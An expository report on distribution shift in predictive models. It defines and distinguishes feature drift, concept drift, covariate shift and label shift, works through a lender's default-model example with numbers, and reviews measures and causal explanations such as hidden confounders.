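# Feature Drift and Concept Drift: How They Differ, Why They Occur Together, and What to Monitor

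## What can change after a model is trained, and what the changes are called

A predictive model learns from data collected in one period or place and is then used in another. If conditions change between the two, its predictions may get worse. There are two basic kinds of change. In *feature drift*, the inputs change, either because unfamiliar cases appear or because familiar ones appear in new proportions. In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same input leads to a given outcome more or less often than before. One event often produces both. Researchers also use the names so loosely that two papers on "concept drift" may be about different things.

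For example, a consumer lender trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will default (fail to repay). The model has one input, X, which is the debt recorded in the applicant's credit file. The target, Y, is whether the applicant defaults or repays. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default as a score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses the loan if the score is above a cut-off. Real lenders use many more inputs, but one is enough to show how the two kinds of drift differ.

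The credit file may omit some loans, and it contains nothing about the applicant's job security, which affects repayment. A quantity that affects the target but is not among the model's inputs is a *hidden variable*. The outcome also comes late, since a loan granted in January may go bad the following winter. A recorded outcome is usually called a *label*, and the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome is the *label delay*.

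Adams, Tasoulis and colleagues (2010) called changes in borrower populations a fundamental problem for models of creditworthiness, one that makes them perform worse as they age. Pavlidis, Tasoulis and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive consumer credit classification*, attributed these changes to factors including unexpected turns in the economy.

### Distributions, errors and tests

In the lender's loan data, the input X is the borrower's recorded debt, and the outcome Y is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The *joint distribution*, P(X,Y), gives the share of loans with each combination of debt and outcome. The *marginal distribution* of the input, P(X), gives the share with each level of debt, whatever the outcome. The *conditional distribution*, P(Y|X), gives the shares of borrowers with a particular debt who repaid and who defaulted. These are long-run shares, and the lender's past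 loans are a sample from them. The joint distribution is the product of the marginal and the conditional, so it cannot change unless at least one of them does. The *reference distribution* is the joint distribution in the period whose data the lender used to train or validate the model, and the *current distribution* is the joint distribution of the data the model receives now.

Once the lender applies a cut-off, the model is a classifier that sorts applicants into expected defaulters and expected repayers. Its *error rate* is the share of applicants it puts in the wrong class. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) expresses this as an average over the joint distribution. Either kind of drift can change the error rate, because the average depends both on how many applicants there are at each level of debt and on whether those applicants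 repay. The error rate counts refusing a good customer and accepting a defaulter as equally bad, although few lenders would consider them so.

Scores are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that one in ten applicants with a score of 0.1 defaults. This is a different property from a low error rate. A model that gives every applicant the overall default rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling borrowers apart. Scores that are all too low may still rank borrowers very well.

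This month's applications will almost always differ somewhat from last year's, even if both come from the same distribution, because two samples rarely match exactly. A *statistical test* calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and signals a change when that probability falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold sets the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often the test signals a change when nothing has changed. At 5 per cent, a lender that checks twenty inputs every week should expect about one false alarm a week. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more changes. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) divide drift detection into four stages: gathering the data, condensing them, measuring the difference and testing its significance. They argue that without the test, nobody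 can tell drift from noise. A statistically significant change can still be unimportant, since a test on a million applications will detect a change in average debt too small for any lender to care about.

### Where the terms came from

*Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) is usually credited with introducing concept drift. In the machine learning of the time, a "concept" was a category that a program had to learn from examples, such as the weather conditions that lead to rain. Schlimmer and Granger's program, STAGGER, took in examples one by one. A failed prediction could mean either that the example was a fluke or that the concept had begun to drift, and it was difficult to tell which. They wrote that after a volcanic eruption, combinations of features that once predicted rain may no longer do so. They also described a fox that has to revise its idea of prey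 as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. The fox example involves two changes, in the colours that the fox sees and in what each colour signifies. Their second paper that year, *Beyond Incremental Processing*, had "Tracking Concept Drift" in its subtitle.

Widmer and Kubat introduced the distinction between "real" and "virtual" drift in their 1993 paper, *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*. They defined real drift as reflecting a change in the world, such as when fashion alters what counts as modern music. Virtual drift occurs only in the computer model, either because the model lacks a relevant feature or because the training examples arrived in a skewed order. In their 1996 paper, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, they described concept drift as a change in the target caused by a change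 in hidden context.

Later work kept the terms "real drift" and "virtual drift" but changed which cases each one covers. Suppose a recession makes jobs less secure, and borrowers with the same recorded debt default more often than before. If the relationship between default, debt and job security is unchanged, this is virtual drift under the 1993 definition, because the problem is that the model lacks job security as a feature. Under the current standard definition it is real drift, because P(Y|X) has changed for the X that the model receives. The current definition is more useful to a lender, who has to work with the inputs it has, but statements about "virtual drift" from the 1990s may not hold under it.

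In statistics, Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced *covariate shift* (a covariate is an input variable) in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The shift did not have to happen over time. In a sample survey or a designed experiment, the observed cases can differ in their covariates from the population the researcher cares about. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight the observations by how common their covariates are in the population relative to the sample. The weighting helps when the statistical model has the wrong form, but the ordinary unweighted fit is best in large samples when the form is right. A lender's records are a skewed sample of this sort because the lender never learns how the applicants it refused would have behaved, a problem credit scorers call reject inference.

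In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the field and listed half a dozen names for the general phenomenon, including "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining". They called the confusion a "disservice to the field" and recommended *dataset shift*, the title phrase of an earlier collection of papers, for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. Other groups published taxonomies over the next four years, but these were also inconsistent with one another.

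### One name, several meanings

"Concept drift" now has three meanings. The broadest is any change in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and classes. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, explain how the term came to be used this broadly. If a concept is a rule that assigns each input to one class, two loan applicants with identical files cannot have different outcomes, but in practice they do. Researchers therefore replaced the rule with the probabilities of the classes and of the inputs within each class. Together, these determine the joint distribution, so a change in the inputs alone counts as concept drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use the term in this sense, as do Lu and colleagues and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026).

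In the middle sense, concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks perform over time, uses this definition. The narrowest sense also requires P(X) to stay the same, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns models of student learning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had earlier included the same condition in their definition of "concept shift", which left them with no name for a simultaneous change in P(Y|X) and P(X). They set such changes aside as rarer than the other shifts and, for the time being, impossible to solve. They gave no count to show that these changes are rarer, and Lu and colleagues state the opposite, that the two changes occur together in many real applications. If Lu and colleagues are right, the narrowest definition excludes much of the drift that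 occurs in practice.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) can be cited for more than one definition of concept drift. Its abstract ties the term to the relation between input and target, while its formal definition covers any change in their joint distribution. Its example separates the cases well. A reader looking for a flat wants news about dwelling houses and ignores news about holiday homes. If a new editor changes the site's writing style, the inputs change but the reader's interests stay the same. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses become irrelevant, which is real drift.

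"Virtual drift", "covariate shift" and "data drift" all refer to a change in P(X), and authors often use them interchangeably. They differ in what they imply about P(Y|X). Gama and colleagues first describe virtual drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) alone, then drop that condition a few lines later. They also cite one earlier author who says virtual drift moves the boundary between the classes and another who says it leaves the target concept unchanged. "Covariate shift" usually implies that P(Y|X) stays fixed, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined it by a *change* in P(Y|X). "Data drift" is used even more loosely. Hinder and colleagues report it as another name for virtual drift, whereas NannyML, which develops model-monitoring tools, uses it for any change in the joint distribution. The naming still hasn't settled. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*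 (2026) calls real drift "distributional shift", which many others use as an umbrella term for all of these changes.

"Feature drift" can mean either covariate shift or a type of concept drift. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) uses it as a synonym for covariate shift. In research on data streams, where examples arrive continuously and the model learns as it goes, it can mean a change in which features matter. *A Survey on Feature Drift Adaptation* (Barddal, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a feature's becoming, or ceasing to be, relevant to the prediction, and classes it as a type of concept drift that may occur with or without a change in P(X). The survey's example is a collection of 9,324 e-mails in which each feature records whether one word is present. Around the 1,500th message, the words "directed" and "info" gradually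 begin to trade places in how informative they are about whether a message is spam. The lender would see the same thing if recorded debt stopped predicting default and another entry in the file began to predict it.

### The usage from here on

Webb and colleagues resolve the confusion over terms by defining each change by the part of the distribution that changes. Their definitions can overlap, so they add the word "pure" when the other part stays the same. This report follows their scheme but uses more familiar names. It uses "feature drift" only for a change in P(X), never for a change in a feature's relevance, and it uses "data drift" only when reporting a source's claims.

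| Name | Inputs, P(X) | Target given inputs | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | change | may or may not change | virtual drift, covariate drift, data drift |
| Covariate shift | change | stays fixed | pure covariate drift, virtual drift, feature drift, population drift |
| Concept drift | may or may not change | changes | real drift, class drift |
| Pure concept drift | stay fixed | changes | pure class drift, concept shift, concept drift |
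| Label shift | usually change | usually changes | prior probability shift |
| Joint drift | at least one of the two changes | at least one of the two changes | concept drift, dataset shift, data drift |

Label shift is defined by splitting the joint distribution into P(Y) and P(X|Y), rather than P(X) and P(Y|X). The share of defaulters, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of debts among defaulters and among repayers, P(X|Y), stays the same. A rise in the default rate does not establish label shift on its own, because P(X|Y) may have changed too. Webb and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a defect rate of 10 per cent, and then halves the defect rate of one. The overall defect rate falls, but so does the improved product's share of the defects, from a half to a third. P(X|Y) has therefore changed, and the case is pure concept drift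 rather than label shift.

Hinder and colleagues restate these definitions by treating the date of each record as another variable. If the date of an application carries no information about the applicant's debt, there is no feature drift. If, among applicants with the same debt, the date carries no information about who defaults, there is no concept drift. The lender can check the first condition as soon as applications come in, but it can't check the second until borrowers have had time to default.

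## The formal statement, with a worked example

Suppose the lender's credit files record only whether an applicant's debt is low (X=0) or high (X=1), and let Y=1 stand for default and Y=0 for repayment. The joint distribution then consists of four shares, each of them a product:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

In the reference period, 20% of borrowers have high debt, so P(X=1) = 0.2. The default rate is 10% among low-debt borrowers, so P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.1, and 70% among high-debt borrowers, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.7. High-debt borrowers who default make up 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 of all borrowers, and low-debt borrowers who default make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the overall default rate is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. High-debt borrowers who repay make up 0.06 of all borrowers, and low-debt borrowers who repay make up 0.72.

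With P₀ for the reference distribution and P₁ for the current one, feature drift is P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), and concept drift is P₀(Y|X) ≠ P₁(Y|X) for at least one level of debt. This leaves four possibilities:

| | Target given inputs stays fixed | Target given inputs changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs stay fixed** | no drift | pure concept drift |
| **Inputs change** | covariate shift | feature drift and concept drift together |

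Lu and colleagues treat the three cells that contain a change as "sources" of drift, and the worked example has one case for each. In case A, the share of high-debt borrowers rises to 0.5, but the default rate at each level of debt stays the same. In case B, the share stays at 0.2, but the default rate among high-debt borrowers falls to 40 per cent, perhaps because of a fall in interest rates that the credit file does not record. Case C combines the two changes.

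| | Reference | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers with high debt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Default rate at low debt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Default rate at high debt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Overall default rate | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. But a change in the overall default rate doesn't reliably show which of them changed. In case C the rate rises, even though low-debt borrowers are no riskier than before and high-debt borrowers are much safer. If the high-debt share had risen to 0.4 instead of 0.5, the overall rate would have been 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22, the same as its reference value, despite both kinds of drift.

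With more than one input, X stands for the whole file and P(X) for the joint distribution of everything in it. Feature drift can occur even if no single input's distribution changes. If debt and income used to rise together and no longer do, their separate histograms may both look the same as last year. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) covers this case by defining a feature as drifting if its distribution changes over time when some set of the other features is held fixed.

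### The other factorisation, and label shift

The same four shares also factor in the opposite order:

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

In label shift, only the first factor changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. A disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. But Webb and colleagues note that in many real tasks, some inputs influence the label, others result from it, and others share a cause with it. A lender's file might well contain all three kinds. For example, a large debt can cause a default, while a missed payment on another account may be an early symptom of the same financial trouble.

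In the reference period, 0.14/0.22 = 64 per cent of defaulters and 0.06/0.78 = 8 per cent of repayers have high debt. Suppose label shift raises the default rate to 40 per cent, leaving these two percentages unchanged. High-debt borrowers then make up 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 30 per cent of all borrowers. Their default rate rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and that of low-debt borrowers rises from 10 to 21 per cent. In Case A the overall default rate is also 40 per cent, but P(Y|X) stays fixed and P(X|Y) changes, so that 88 per cent of defaulters and 25 per cent of repayers have high debt.

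Label shift nearly always produces concept drift because it multiplies the odds of default by the same factor at every level of debt. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Here the factor is (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.22/0.78) = 2.36, so the odds rise from 7/3 to 5.5 at high debt and from 1/9 to 0.26 at low debt. This multiplication changes every probability except 0 and 1, which explains why *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions an exception where label shift and covariate shift can hold at once if the inputs completely determine the label.

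The label shift assumption is popular partly because it lets a modeller infer the new class proportions without any new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proves that under label shift a fixed model's predictions have the same distribution within each class as before. Suppose the lender's model flags every high-debt borrower as an expected defaulter. It should still flag 64 per cent of defaulters and 8 per cent of repayers. If it flags 30 per cent of current borrowers, the default rate must be about 40 per cent, since a higher or lower rate would change the share flagged.

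The inference is reliable only if the assumption holds. In case A, the model flags half of all borrowers, and the same arithmetic gives a default rate of 76 per cent when the true rate is 40. Case C also gives 76 per cent, but the true rate is 25. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six methods for estimating class shares from unlabelled data under several simulated kinds of shift. Many methods known to work well under label shift failed under other kinds, and none worked well under all of them.

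Covariate shift and label shift can also occur in sequence. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, describes the result by the ratio of the current share to the reference share for each combination of debt level and outcome. In case A, the ratio is 0.625 for low-debt borrowers and 2.5 for high-debt ones, whatever the outcome. Under label shift, it depends only on the outcome. After any sequence of the two shifts, the ratio is a factor for the debt times a factor for the outcome. Tasche also proves the converse, that any change with ratios of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The proof covers numerical labels as well as classes.

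Cases B and C do not have this form. In the reference period, the odds of default are 21 times as high for high-debt borrowers as for low-debt ones. When the input has two values, no sequence of covariate and label shifts can change that ratio, yet in cases B and C it falls to 6. The concept drift that comes with label shift is thus limited to multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. In case B, by contrast, debt itself has become a weaker sign of default.

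*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) relaxes the assumption in another way, by letting the change in P(Y) differ between groups. For example, a disease might become more common among older people and less common among younger people, while its symptoms at a given age stay the same.

### Time as another variable

With T for the date of a record, the restatement of drift by Hinder and colleagues comes down to statistical dependence: of X on T for feature drift, of Y on T given X for concept drift, and of the pair (X,Y) on T for joint drift. (Their survey has "independence" in the case of concept drift, but they evidently mean dependence.)

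Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019) proved the equivalence in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*. They start with a distribution over the times at which records arrive and a data distribution for each time. Drift exists if two arrival times drawn at random have a positive chance of having different data distributions. A change so brief that no record could fall within it does not count. The older practice was to compare the distributions behind the records in a particular sample. Hinder and colleagues note that, under this practice, two people who sample the same source over the same months at different frequencies may disagree about whether it drifted.

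The reformulation turns the search for drift into a test of independence, and nobody has to decide in advance where the reference period ends. Hinder and colleagues show how that decision can hide a change, using the example of a quantity whose average rises and falls in a regular wave. Two windows that each cover a whole number of cycles have identical distributions, so comparing them finds no change. If the lender's applicants carry more debt every December, comparing one full year with the next would miss this pattern, while a test for dependence on the date could find it.

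All of this assumes that the records are independent of one another. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) shows what goes wrong when they are not. In one example, a signal starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, then switches sign exactly once, at a random moment. Averaged over all possible runs, the probability of +1 is one half at every moment, so the distribution never changes, even though a switch is visible in every run. The paper contrasts a stream of ballots, where each vote is a fresh draw and the distribution is what matters, with the temperature of an object, which has one value at a time.

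Loans fall somewhere between the two. Thousands of borrowers apply each month, but they all live through the same economy. Hinder and colleagues prove that drift and dependence on time become equivalent again when many independent histories are observed, but a lender can only ever see one history of the economy. A recession that is part of the economy's ordinary fluctuations may therefore leave the long-run distribution unchanged and still count as drift for the lender.

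### How large is the change?

Definitions of drift give a yes or a no, and for data that change constantly the answer is always yes. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, argue that a description of the drift is more useful there than another alarm. They measure feature drift by the *total variation distance* between the two input distributions:

½ Σₓ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|

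This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. In cases A and C it is ½(|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3, and in case B it is 0.

Concept drift needs an extra step, because there is a separate distribution of outcomes for each level of debt. Webb and colleagues take the total variation distance at each level and average the results. As weights they use the average of the two input distributions:

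Σₓ ½[P₀(x) + P₁(x)] × ½ Σ_y |P₀(y|x) − P₁(y|x)|

They call this *posterior drift*. In case A it is 0. In case B the default rate of high-debt borrowers changes by 0.3 and their share is 0.2 in both periods, so it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In case C the default rate changes by the same 0.3, but the average of the two shares is (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35, so it is 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105. High-debt borrowers differ between cases B and C only in how many of them there are. A measure of concept drift that averages over inputs therefore depends partly on P(X).

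Other weights are possible. Case C would score 0.06 with the reference shares alone, the same as case B, and 0.15 with the current shares alone. The current shares are useful if a lender wants to know how much the change matters for today's applicants, while fixed reference shares are better for tracking the relation itself from month to month. The average is a compromise, and its main advantage is that swapping the two periods leaves the score unchanged.

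When total variation is applied to the joint distribution, the distances for feature drift and concept drift do not add up to the joint distance. The joint distance is 0.30 in case A, 0.06 in case B and 0.30 in case C, even though case C contains all of case A's change and more. Cases A and C score the same because high-debt repayers and high-debt defaulters both make up a larger share of borrowers than in the reference period, so the high-debt group's total gain is 0.30 however it divides between them. A lender who tracked only the joint distance could not distinguish an influx of risky borrowers from an influx of borrowers who had become much safer.

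A measure from information theory does add up. Let E mark the period that a record comes from. The *mutual information* I(X;E) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about the period. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, apply the chain rule for mutual information:

I(X,Y;E) = I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X)

The left side measures joint drift. The term I(X;E) measures feature drift, and I(Y;E|X) measures concept drift as the information the outcome adds about the period once the debt is known.

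In case A, if we pool equal numbers of records from the two periods, the share of high-debt borrowers is 0.35. A yes-or-no quantity with that probability has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 0.934 bits. The entropies within the two periods are 0.722 and 1 bit, which average 0.861 bits. The difference, 0.073 bits, is I(X;E). The same method gives the other entries in the table.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
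|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of the inputs | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Posterior drift | 0 | 0.06 | 0.105 |
| Total variation of the joint distribution | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Information about the period in X (bits) | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Further information in Y, given X (bits) | 0 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Information in X and Y together (bits) | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.092 |

Here case C does score higher than case A. Its concept-drift term is again larger than case B's because the average over X still uses the pooled input distribution. The drawback of an additive measure is that the result depends on the proportion of records from each period. If only one record in ten were current, case A would score 0.028 bits instead of 0.073, even though the borrowers were no different. Scores are comparable only if the proportions are the same.

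None of these measures works well with many inputs. Webb and colleagues prove that total variation cannot fall as inputs are added, and with many inputs it tends towards 1 as small differences accumulate. If a hundred independent yes-or-no inputs each go from 50 to 55 per cent "yes", total variation is 0.05 for any one of them and about 0.38 for all of them together. With a thousand such inputs it is about 0.89. Webb and colleagues therefore measure drift separately for single inputs and small combinations of inputs.

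They also restrict their measures to discrete data and sort each numerical input into five bins. Twenty inputs with five bins each give more than 95 trillion possible combinations, so most will contain no borrowers and very few will contain borrowers from both periods. Without an assumption about how borrowers with similar inputs behave, there is almost no data for estimating posterior drift.

### Inputs that occur in only one period

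More data can fill an empty combination of feature values unless the distribution gives that combination zero probability. The *support* of a distribution is the region of input space where it puts probability, and feature drift can move the current distribution outside the reference distribution's support.

Suppose the lender begins to accept borrowers with very high debt (X=2), whom it used to refuse. They make up a tenth of current borrowers, and 80 per cent of them default, so P(Y=1|X=2) is now 0.8. We cannot say whether the concept has changed for these borrowers, because this probability is undefined in the reference period. It is the share of borrowers who have very high debt and default, divided by the share who have very high debt, and both shares were zero.

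Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that no convention can settle the missing probability. One can set it to any number between 0 and 1 without changing any probability in the reference distribution, so no choice is more correct than another. An average of P₀(Y|X) over the current inputs is therefore arbitrary. In the example, posterior drift gives very-high-debt borrowers a weight of (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05. Their contribution is 0 if the missing default rate is set to 0.8, and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 if it is set to 0. More reference data would not narrow that range.

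Because outcome distributions can differ by at most 1, the uncertainty in posterior drift is at most half the probability outside the shared support, summed over both periods. The lender can ignore this uncertainty if one current borrower in a thousand has an unprecedented level of debt, but can measure little of the drift if most do.

Some definitions still give an answer. In the chain rule, a debt of X=2 already identifies the record as current, so the outcome can add no further information about that. These records therefore add nothing to the concept drift term, I(Y;E|X), and the newcomers count entirely as feature drift. The formulation in terms of time behaves the same way. Tasche's formal definition of covariate shift requires a single function to describe P(Y|X) on the supports of both the reference and current distributions. If the two supports did not overlap, some function would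 always fit, and any change would qualify as covariate shift.

Tasche's results avoid this by assuming *absolute continuity*, which means that anything with zero probability in the reference period also has zero probability now. Tasche calls this "a rather strong assumption". It rules out new kinds of borrower but allows old kinds to disappear. Similarly, Federici and colleagues point out that a model's predictions are not guaranteed where the training distribution has zero probability, unless one assumes something about how the relation extends beyond the data.

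### Comparing neighbours instead

Chen and Xia (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) replace the comparison at a single point with a comparison between neighbours. Very-high-debt borrowers have no counterparts in the reference period, but high-debt borrowers are close to them, so one can compare the two groups' default rates. An earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), calls these comparisons "point" and "pair" shift. Point shift is defined only for inputs that both periods share, while pair shift can be calculated between any reference input and any current one.

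*Optimal transport* determines which inputs to pair. The reference distribution is like a pile of sand that has to be reshaped into the current one. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The best plan minimizes the total of amount moved times distance, so it leaves as much sand as possible where it is and moves the rest to nearby places. Chen and Xia use an *entropic* version, which adds a penalty of strength β on plans that concentrate too much on particular pairs. When β is above zero, there is exactly one best plan.

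The transport cost of that plan is their measure of covariate shift. For concept shift, they calculate the distance between the reference outcomes at one end of each pair in the plan and the current outcomes at the other, then average over the plan. If default and repayment are one unit apart, the distance for each pair is the difference in default rates.

For the lender with the new borrowers, suppose that in the current period 80 per cent of borrowers have low debt, 10 per cent high and 10 per cent very high, and that the low- and high-debt groups default as often as before. If neighbouring levels of debt are one unit apart and β is negligibly small, the optimal plan leaves all the low-debt borrowers and half the high-debt ones in place and moves the other half up a level. Those who stay contribute nothing, and those who move contribute 0.1 × |0.7 − 0.8| = 0.01. Posterior drift could give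 only a range from 0 to 0.04. The single figure of 0.01 assumes that borrowers with very high debt would have defaulted about as often in the reference period as those with high debt did.

The same calculation gives less reassuring results for the three original cases. In case B the inputs have not changed, so the plan pairs each group with itself and the score is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, equal to posterior drift. In case A the plan must move 30 per cent of borrowers from low debt to high, so it compares a reference default rate of 0.1 with a current one of 0.7. The resulting concept shift is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, even though the relation between debt and default has not changed. In case C the score is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.15, which is lower than in case A, even though P(Y|X) did change in case C.

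An example with only two levels of debt is crude because the nearest neighbour of a low-debt borrower is a high-debt one. A finer scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every borrower's debt rises by £1,000, and the probability of default has always risen by two percentage points per £1,000, each pair differs by two points and the measured concept shift is 0.02. A steep relation gives a score above zero whenever the inputs move, even if the relation itself is unchanged. Chen and Xia built the measure to put an upper limit on a model's error in new conditions, and for that purpose overestimating the shift is safer than underestimating it. The measure can mislead when used to tell concept drift from feature drift, especially when the inputs have moved a long way, which is also when supports are likely to differ.

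The pairing also depends on how distance is measured. If the file records debt and age, the closest past counterpart of a 25-year-old who owes £60,000 might be a 25-year-old who owed £50,000 or a 40-year-old who owed £60,000, depending on how many pounds of debt the analyst treats as equivalent to a year of age. In their tests on images, Chen and Xia measured distance between a neural network's internal representations, so using a different network could change the measured concept shift for the same images.

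Their DataShifts algorithm estimates both quantities from samples. It needs inputs and outcomes from both periods, so it is subject to label delay. The steps are as follows:

1. Compute the entropic transport plan between the two samples of inputs, with β at 0.01 by default.
2. Estimate covariate shift from the transport cost, after a correction. In high dimensions even two samples from one distribution lie far apart, so the algorithm splits each sample in half and uses the distance between the halves to remove the part that comes from sampling.
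3. Estimate concept shift by averaging the distance between the recorded outcomes of paired records, with the plan as weights.

Step 3 compares individual outcomes rather than default rates, which inflates the estimate when outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with the same debt and the same 70 per cent risk will have different outcomes 42 per cent of the time. On two large samples from the reference period, with no drift, the algorithm would give a concept shift of about 0.23. In case B it would give about 0.25, where the definition gives 0.06. The lender could measure the no-drift baseline by comparing two halves of its reference data, but would then have to detect a small increase over a large baseline.

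Chen and Xia prove an upper bound on the bias that depends on the error of the best possible predictor. They also measured the bias on synthetic data with a true concept shift of 1.0. The estimate was too high by 0.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, by 0.49 at 1, and by 10.3 at 10, where noise made up nearly all of the estimate. The choice of β mattered much less. On a set of coloured handwritten digits, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 increased the estimated concept shift only from 1.446 to 1.490 and cut the computing time by more than half.

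Chen and Xia also applied the algorithm to data from a public competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes. The data covered 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on 60 families and tested it on each of the other 120. The estimated limits on the error followed the actual errors fairly closely, and they concluded that the contestants had done poorly because of large concept shift between families. The limits may well be sound, but this explanation is less certain. Families whose inputs lie far apart would get a high concept-shift score even if the same steep relation between inputs and stability held for all of them, and noisy stability measurements would raise the score further.

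## Why one cause often produces both

In the examples so far, we changed the share of high-debt borrowers and their default rates by hand. In practice, a change starts with an event, such as a recession, an epidemic or a new admission rule, and few events change only one of the two distributions.

### A hidden variable behind both

Suppose some regions are in recession and the credit file does not record which ones. Let Z=1 for borrowers who live in those regions and Z=0 for everyone else. A recession pushes more people into high debt and also makes borrowers more likely to default at any given level of debt.

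| | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers with high debt | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Default rate at low debt | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Default rate at high debt | 0.4 | 0.8 |

These six numbers stay the same throughout. The only thing that changes is P(Z=1), the share of borrowers who live in a recession region, which rises from 0.1 to 0.6. (If the recession is national, everyone has the same Z in a given month, and 0.1 and 0.6 are shares of the months in each period.)

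The lender cannot see Z, so its data show averages over the two kinds of region. For the inputs, the average is

P(X) = Σ_z P(X|z) P(z)

The share of high-debt borrowers was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 and is now 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, which is feature drift. The default rate at a given level of debt is also an average, but with different weights:

P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X,z) P(z|X)

The weight P(z|X) is the share of borrowers *with that debt* who live in each kind of region, and by Bayes' rule it equals P(X|z)P(z)/P(X). In the reference period, 23 in every 100 borrowers had high debt, and 5 of those 23 lived in a recession region. Now 38 in every 100 have high debt, and 30 of those 38 live in a recession region. The weight on recession at high debt has therefore risen from 0.22 to 0.79. This raises the default rate at high debt from 0.78 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 0.8 = 0.49 to 0.21 × 0.4 + 0.79 ×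 0.8 = 0.72. The default rate at low debt has risen from 0.06 to 0.15. These changes are concept drift, even though a borrower with a given debt in a given kind of region is as risky as before.

The default rate at high debt is an average of 0.4 and 0.8, so it stays between those values however far the recession spreads. A rate of 0.9 would mean that something besides Z had changed.

A *causal graph* draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. The lender's graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Removing an arrow shows when the two drifts come apart:

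- Without Z → Y, a recession drives people into debt but makes nobody with a given debt likelier to default. If default rates stay at 0.05 and 0.4 everywhere, the high-debt share still rises from 0.23 to 0.38 while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The result is covariate shift.
- Without Z → X, the high-debt share is 0.2 in every region and P(z|X) is simply P(z). The default rate at high debt rises from 0.44 to 0.64, and at low debt from 0.07 to 0.17, while P(X) does not move. The result is pure concept drift.

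A hidden variable that influences both input and outcome is a *confounder*. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace most distribution shifts to a change in the distribution of some unobserved variable, which they call U. They compare three graphs:

| Graph | What stays fixed when P(U) changes |
|---|---|
| U → X → Y | the target given the inputs |
| U → Y → X | the inputs given the target |
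| U → X and U → Y | only the inputs and target given U |

The first graph gives covariate shift and the second gives label shift. Under the third, P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change at once, and the only thing that stays fixed involves an unmeasured variable. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) likewise attributes simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) to unobserved confounding.

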